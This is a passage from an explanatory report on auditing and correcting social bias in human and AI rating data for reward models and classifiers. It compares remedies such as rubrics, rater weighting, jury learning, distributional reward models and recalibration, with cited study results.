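| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater | To separate a rater's general strictness from their reaction to a cue |
| Every individual label | To see who disagreed, which a majority vote or average hides |
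| The instructions, questions and answer scale | To know whether raters were supposed to give their opinions or apply a rule |
| The context shown with each item | To know which cues the rater could see |

Without a code for each rater, an auditor can't tell 20 strict raters from one strict rater who supplied 20 labels. The code can be a random number, so it doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets behind reward models often include the time of each choice but don't reliably include rater codes. They usually don't record what a rater had seen earlier or how long the rater had been working.

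Auditors may need more than the instructions, because the layout of the task also affects the labels. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that used five versions of the same labelling task. Across the versions, the share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 52 to 59 per cent, and the share marking hate speech from 27 to 34 per cent. They recommend releasing screenshots along with the instructions, describing how the raters were chosen, and recording how long each item took. They also recommend showing items in a random order, since one item can influence the rating of the next. An auditor would need a record of that order to check for this influence.

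Comparisons between groups of raters also require demographic information. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022), which documents the data from Kennedy and colleagues, lists 40 categories for raters and 42 for the targets of comments. Such detail can make a rater identifiable, and some people will reasonably decline to give it. In the data that Homan and colleagues used, 44 raters did not report their race or ethnicity. A matched-pair audit doesn't need this information, because it compares the same raters' reactions to different cues, but it does need a record of the context the raters saw. If a developer keeps the street photographs but discards the captions shown with them, nobody can tell whether a high disorder score came from the street or from the neighbourhood's name.

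## Which remedies work, and what does each give up?

Once an audit shows that a caption or a dialect changes ratings, developers can respond before anyone labels the data, while a model learns from the labels, or after training. Most remedies address differences between raters, but an expectation that all the raters share is harder to reduce. Developers can reduce it most directly before labelling, when they can still change what raters see and are asked.

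### Checklists and rater training

A checklist replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones, such as how many rubbish bags are on the pavement. A neighbourhood's reputation has less influence on these narrow judgments. A rubric is a checklist that assigns points to each item, and developers give rubrics to AI judges as well as people.

Rubrics can make raters agree more. *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests how well AI models judge websites, started with preference labels on which raters often disagreed. Rubrics significantly raised agreement in a trial with 50 examples, and agreement reached 89.7 per cent on a sample of the finished data. But a rubric that led everyone to the same mistake would also raise agreement, so it is more informative to check whether raters are right. In *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing the better of two answers were right 92.0 per cent of the time with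 human-written rubrics, but only 61.0 per cent of the time with rubrics generated by the AI model Gemini, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

Even a rubric written by experts can leave out what matters. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers assessed the answers either by scoring them with a rubric written by legal experts or by choosing between two answers. Rankings from the rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.150 with the intended order, compared with 0.908 for rankings from the choices. Choosing also took less than half as long.

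The gap was much smaller for single judgments. The better answer won 66.9 per cent of direct comparisons and had the higher rubric score 54.2 per cent of the time. The lawyers made about 51 comparisons per task, and combining them probably turned a modest advantage into an almost perfect ranking. It is also harder to list in advance what makes a legal answer good than what counts as litter, so a checklist for streets may lose less. Direct comparison has a drawback too, because it keeps the full effect of a cue that appears in only one of the two items.

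A checklist may not entirely remove that effect either. Yang and colleagues cite evidence of halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score for each item. A rater who thinks a neighbourhood is rough might be quicker to tick "broken paving".

Training can make raters apply a standard more consistently, but it also passes on the trainers' judgment. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Each of 16 raters judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80 per cent of them. If a social expectation had decided five of the researchers' answers, a rater who did not share it but agreed about everything else would have scored 75 per cent and failed.

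These studies measured agreement or accuracy, not the effect of a social cue. Researchers could test whether a checklist reduces *b* by having people rate the same matched pairs with and without it.

### Hiding or supplying context

If raters never see a neighbourhood's name, it can't affect their ratings, even if they would all have reacted to it in the same way. Some cues can be hidden without giving anything up. In the procedure for rating research reports, for example, the software shuffled each pair so that raters couldn't tell which report had originally come first.

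Other cues contain true information. Suppose that disorder in the named neighbourhood really averages 7 with a variance of 3, and that a rater's judgment from a photograph has an error variance of 2. A rater who optimally combines the photograph with the neighbourhood average has an average squared error of 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 1.2, while one who uses the photograph alone has an average squared error of 2. Hiding the name therefore raises the typical error from about 1.1 to 1.4 points, but it stops penalising streets that are better than their neighbourhood's reputation.

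Language models showed a similar trade-off when Nguyen and Lin replaced neighbourhoods' names with coordinates. The penalty for Hispanic areas disappeared in six of seven models, but most models could then hardly tell Chicago's neighbourhoods apart. Dialect is harder to hide than a name, because removing it means rewriting the text.

Giving raters context can help when they lack information, as when Sap and colleagues told them that a tweet was probably in African American English. But when Suvarna and colleagues added surrounding comments to a post, people outside the target group became more likely, on average, to overlook harm that its members saw. Existing moderation tools were also less accurate with the added context, averaging 59.6 per cent.

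### Recruiting or weighting raters to match a population

In their course on collecting data, Eckman and colleagues recommend recruiting many different raters, paying them adequately and writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). If the pool still doesn't match the population, developers can borrow a method from opinion polling and give each group a weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the raters

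Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets. In their simulated population, half the people (type A) were less likely to call a tweet offensive and half (type B) were more likely to. In one unbalanced pool, each tweet had six labels from type A and three from type B. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5 for type B, so each type B label should count twice as much as a type A label. The researchers did this by duplicating the type B labels.

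Suppose that 30 per cent of type A and 70 per cent of type B would call a tweet offensive. The correct figure for the population is 50 per cent, but the unbalanced pool gives 43 per cent on average. Copying the type B labels raises that average to 50 per cent.

The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels. For offensive language, the classifier trained on the weighted labels was about as good at predicting the share of people who would object as one trained on labels from a representative pool. Without weighting, the predictions got worse as the difference between the two types grew. F1 hardly differed between the classifiers, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer, weighting didn't clearly improve predictions across all the tweets, though it seemed to help with those that divided raters most evenly.

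The simulation was favourable to weighting because raters differed only in which of the two types they belonged to. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to the labels. Demographics are often unrelated to the labels, or only weakly related. If two groups' average ratings differ by 0.3 standard deviations, reweighting a pool from a 75–25 split to 50–50 moves the overall average by only 0.075 standard deviations.

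Weighting can also give a few people a lot of influence. If a group makes up 20 per cent of the population but only 2 of 100 raters, each of those two gets a weight of 10. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 100 weighted ratings are about as informative as 38 unweighted ones.

Neither recruitment nor weighting removes an expectation that all raters share. If a neighbourhood's name made both types of rater 10 percentage points more likely to object, the objection rate in a perfectly representative pool would be 60 per cent instead of 50.

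### Predicting each rater separately

Developers can also keep each rater's labels separate during training. Zhang and Çöltekin describe three designs that Davani and colleagues introduced in 2022. The first trains a separate model for each rater, and the second trains one model to output a list of all the raters' labels. The third, which Orlikowski and colleagues also used, gives each rater a separate final layer.

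Zhang and Çöltekin tested how well the third design predicted individual raters' labels. Its F1 score for hate speech was 0.608, compared with 0.415 for a model trained on majority votes. For toxicity, the scores were 0.543 and 0.486. However, the majority-vote model was unusually weak with this text encoder, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of separate layers. The design also needs many labels from each person, which crowdsourced datasets rarely contain.

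A model that accurately predicts each rater's judgments reproduces prejudiced views along with informed ones. A website that has to show or hide a comment still needs a rule for combining those predictions.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, ask the developer to choose that rule openly. The developer fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in them, for example six women and six men, or three Black liberals. The system then reaches a verdict in four steps:

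1. It draws real raters from the dataset who fit each description.
2. A neural network predicts how each of them would rate the comment from 0 to 4, using the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographic groups.
3. It averages the 12 predictions.
4. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median of their averages. A comment counts as toxic if the result is at least 1.

The makeup of the jury can decide the verdict. Suppose that members of group A would give a comment an average rating of 0.6 and members of group B would give it 1.5. A jury with nine A members and three B members averages 0.83, so the comment stays up. A jury with six of each averages 1.05, so the comment counts as toxic. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. In this example, that change is replacing three A members with B members.

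Gordon and colleagues trained the network on 107,620 comments with five ratings each. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier and 0.81 for a version given raters' groups but not their individual identities. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual rater. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

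The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, whose raters were 74 per cent white. On average, the juries changed 13.6 per cent of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The changes tended to concern divisive comments, on which pairs of raters disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the other comments.

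The 13.6 per cent figure doesn't isolate the effect of the jury's composition, because the jury system also used a different and more accurate model. A jury with the same composition as the original dataset would probably have changed some decisions too. The experiment showed that the new verdicts were closer to the views of the people the moderators had chosen, but not that they were better.

Taking a median protects the verdict from mistakes about a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well against errors that affect most of them. They also warn that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist model, and that storing raters' personal details puts their privacy at risk. Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025 that demographic profiles hardly help a model predict the ratings of people it hasn't seen, so a juror represents a few recorded raters more than a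 whole group.

### A spread of rewards instead of one score

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, which hides whether raters agreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and developers fit both to raters' choices:

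P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns the standardised difference into a probability, using the bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1, A wins 76 per cent of the time when both standard deviations are 1, but only 59 per cent when both are 3. A second version divides the reward scale into steps and predicts the probability of each.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With the first version, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. The drop revealed that raters had used different standards, although the researchers had not given the model that information.

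Developers can also use the spread to avoid disputed answers, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range instead of at its average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. The second version did so 32.1 per cent of the time when it used averages, but only 13.4 per cent when it used the first percentile. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, two points below the standard model's.

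The same caution could let a prejudiced minority veto an answer. Suppose an answer in African American English has an average reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because a few raters strongly object to the dialect. A duller answer has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the fifth percentile, their rewards are about −1.5 and 0.0, so ranking by that percentile would favor the duller answer despite its lower average.

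Choices between answers also can't fully determine the averages and standard deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as does adding the same number to every average. In their tests, the version with both performed about as well as a standard reward model.

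Their solution is to add two rough quality labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" means a reward of at least 0 and "good" means at least 1. If 84 per cent of raters would call an answer acceptable and 50 per cent would call it good, its average reward must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. With training data from the MultiPref dataset, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2 per cent to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent.

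However, other AI models produced the added labels, so part of the gain may come from what those models had already learned, and their biases could also enter the new model. On a second test, the standard reward model was slightly more accurate than one of the improved versions (59.3 against 58.2 per cent).

A spread of reward scores doesn't show who disagrees. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its reward distributions had several peaks more often when raters disagreed more, which helps find polarising answers. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that distributional preference learning can't track one person's views across answers, because it averages over raters for each answer. As a compromise, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes learning a small set of reward functions, each representing a consistent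 set of views, that together reproduce the split among raters without identifying them.

If all raters mark down a dialect by the same amount, all these methods learn the lower reward, and the small spread makes that reward look uncontroversial.

### Does keeping disagreement produce better models?

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train AI systems to reflect people's different values. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many studies measure how far models fall short of this, but few train a model to match the distribution of people's values.

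In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts, then trained seven language models on the ratings. The table shows how much each method reduced the models' toxicity, compared with no training on the ratings.

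| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. But averaging did nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the strength of people's ratings rather than their separate perspectives. Using only the answers on which raters fully agreed probably did badly in part because these were only about 15 per cent of the total, which left little training data.

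The choice of raters mattered less than how their ratings were combined. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035, less than half the gap between using all the ratings and majority voting. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models' toxicity, so the results depend on its scoring and don't show which training best represented the raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that training on diverse ratings doesn't produce a pluralistic system if the training still ends by selecting one acceptable answer and discarding the others.

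### Written principles

Some developers replace most of the unguided ratings with written principles. In Constitutional AI, for example, an AI model judges answers against principles the developers wrote. Everyone can read and criticise the principles, and differences in raters' strictness no longer matter. Ali and colleagues object that such methods avoid human disagreement by fixing the values in advance, which may impose a narrow set of values.

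The evidence on quality is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. In their own legal tasks, however, both AI judges and lawyers did worse with rubrics than with comparisons. An AI judge's own expectations can also affect how it applies a neutral principle, as seems to have happened when the models Sachdeva and Boudol tested judged comments about Muslims.

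### Corrections after training

Recalibration changes a finished model's scores or its cutoff. If a model is too strict about everything, raising the cutoff fixes this. If an audit shows that a caption adds 0.4 points, developers can subtract 0.4 whenever the caption appears. This correction works even if every rater shared the expectation. But if the estimate comes from only 40 matched pairs, as in the earlier example, the correction could be 0.32 points too large or too small. The system must also detect the cue reliably, which is harder for a dialect than for a caption.

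Prompting takes fewer resources but is less predictable. When Occhipinti and colleagues told models to judge offensiveness as a Black rater, the models matched real Black raters less closely than they did without that instruction. GPT-4o-mini still penalised Hispanic areas of Los Angeles after being told each neighbourhood's crime rank.

Members of affected groups can find mistakes that developers would miss, though they may share the social expectations behind those mistakes. Gordon and colleagues suggest publishing a jury's composition and letting anyone test how a different jury would decide, so that people can challenge the choice of jury. Labels from affected groups may also help with training. A Llama model that Suvarna and colleagues trained on such labels outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5 per cent. But training on a majority vote of insiders and outsiders worked almost as well,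 so most of the gain probably came from training on posts similar to those in the test.

The table matches each remedy with the differences it can reach.

| Remedy | What it can correct | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist or rubric | Vague standards, and possibly a shared expectation | Agreement of 89.7% on websites, but a correlation of only 0.150 with quality in legal work | May leave out what matters |
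| Rater training | Differences in strictness and interpretation | Detailed guidelines raised agreement on hate speech to 93.7% | Passes on the trainers' expectations |
| Hiding a cue | An expectation, even a shared one | Removing names ended the Los Angeles penalty in six of seven models | Loses true information |
| Supplying context | Misunderstandings | Fewer AAE tweets called offensive; mixed results for surrounding comments | May lead raters to overlook harm |
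| Recruiting or weighting | Differences between groups | Better calibration for offensive language in a simulation; no clear gain for hate speech | A few raters may count for a lot |
| Predicting each rater | Consistent differences between individuals | F1 of 0.608 against 0.415, with a weak baseline | Needs many labels per person and keeps prejudiced views |
| Jury learning | An unexamined choice of whose views count | Changed 13.6% of decisions | Someone must choose the jury; privacy |
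| Spread of rewards | Hidden disagreement about an answer | Harmful preferences fell from 25.1% to 13.4% with cautious scoring | Doesn't show who disagrees; a minority can veto answers |
| Keeping all ratings | Views lost in a majority vote | 53% larger reduction in toxicity | Little gain over averaging |
| Written principles | Differences in raters' standards | Better instruction-following in some work, worse rankings in law | Fixes the writers' values in advance |
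| Recalibration | General strictness, or a shared expectation of known size | Follows from the label equation, if the audit is accurate | Needs an independent benchmark and reliable detection of the cue |
| Prompting | Uncertain | Lowered the match with Black raters by 0.074 | Unpredictable |
| Review by affected groups | Mistakes that outsiders miss | Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts | Extra work for reviewers, who may share the expectation |
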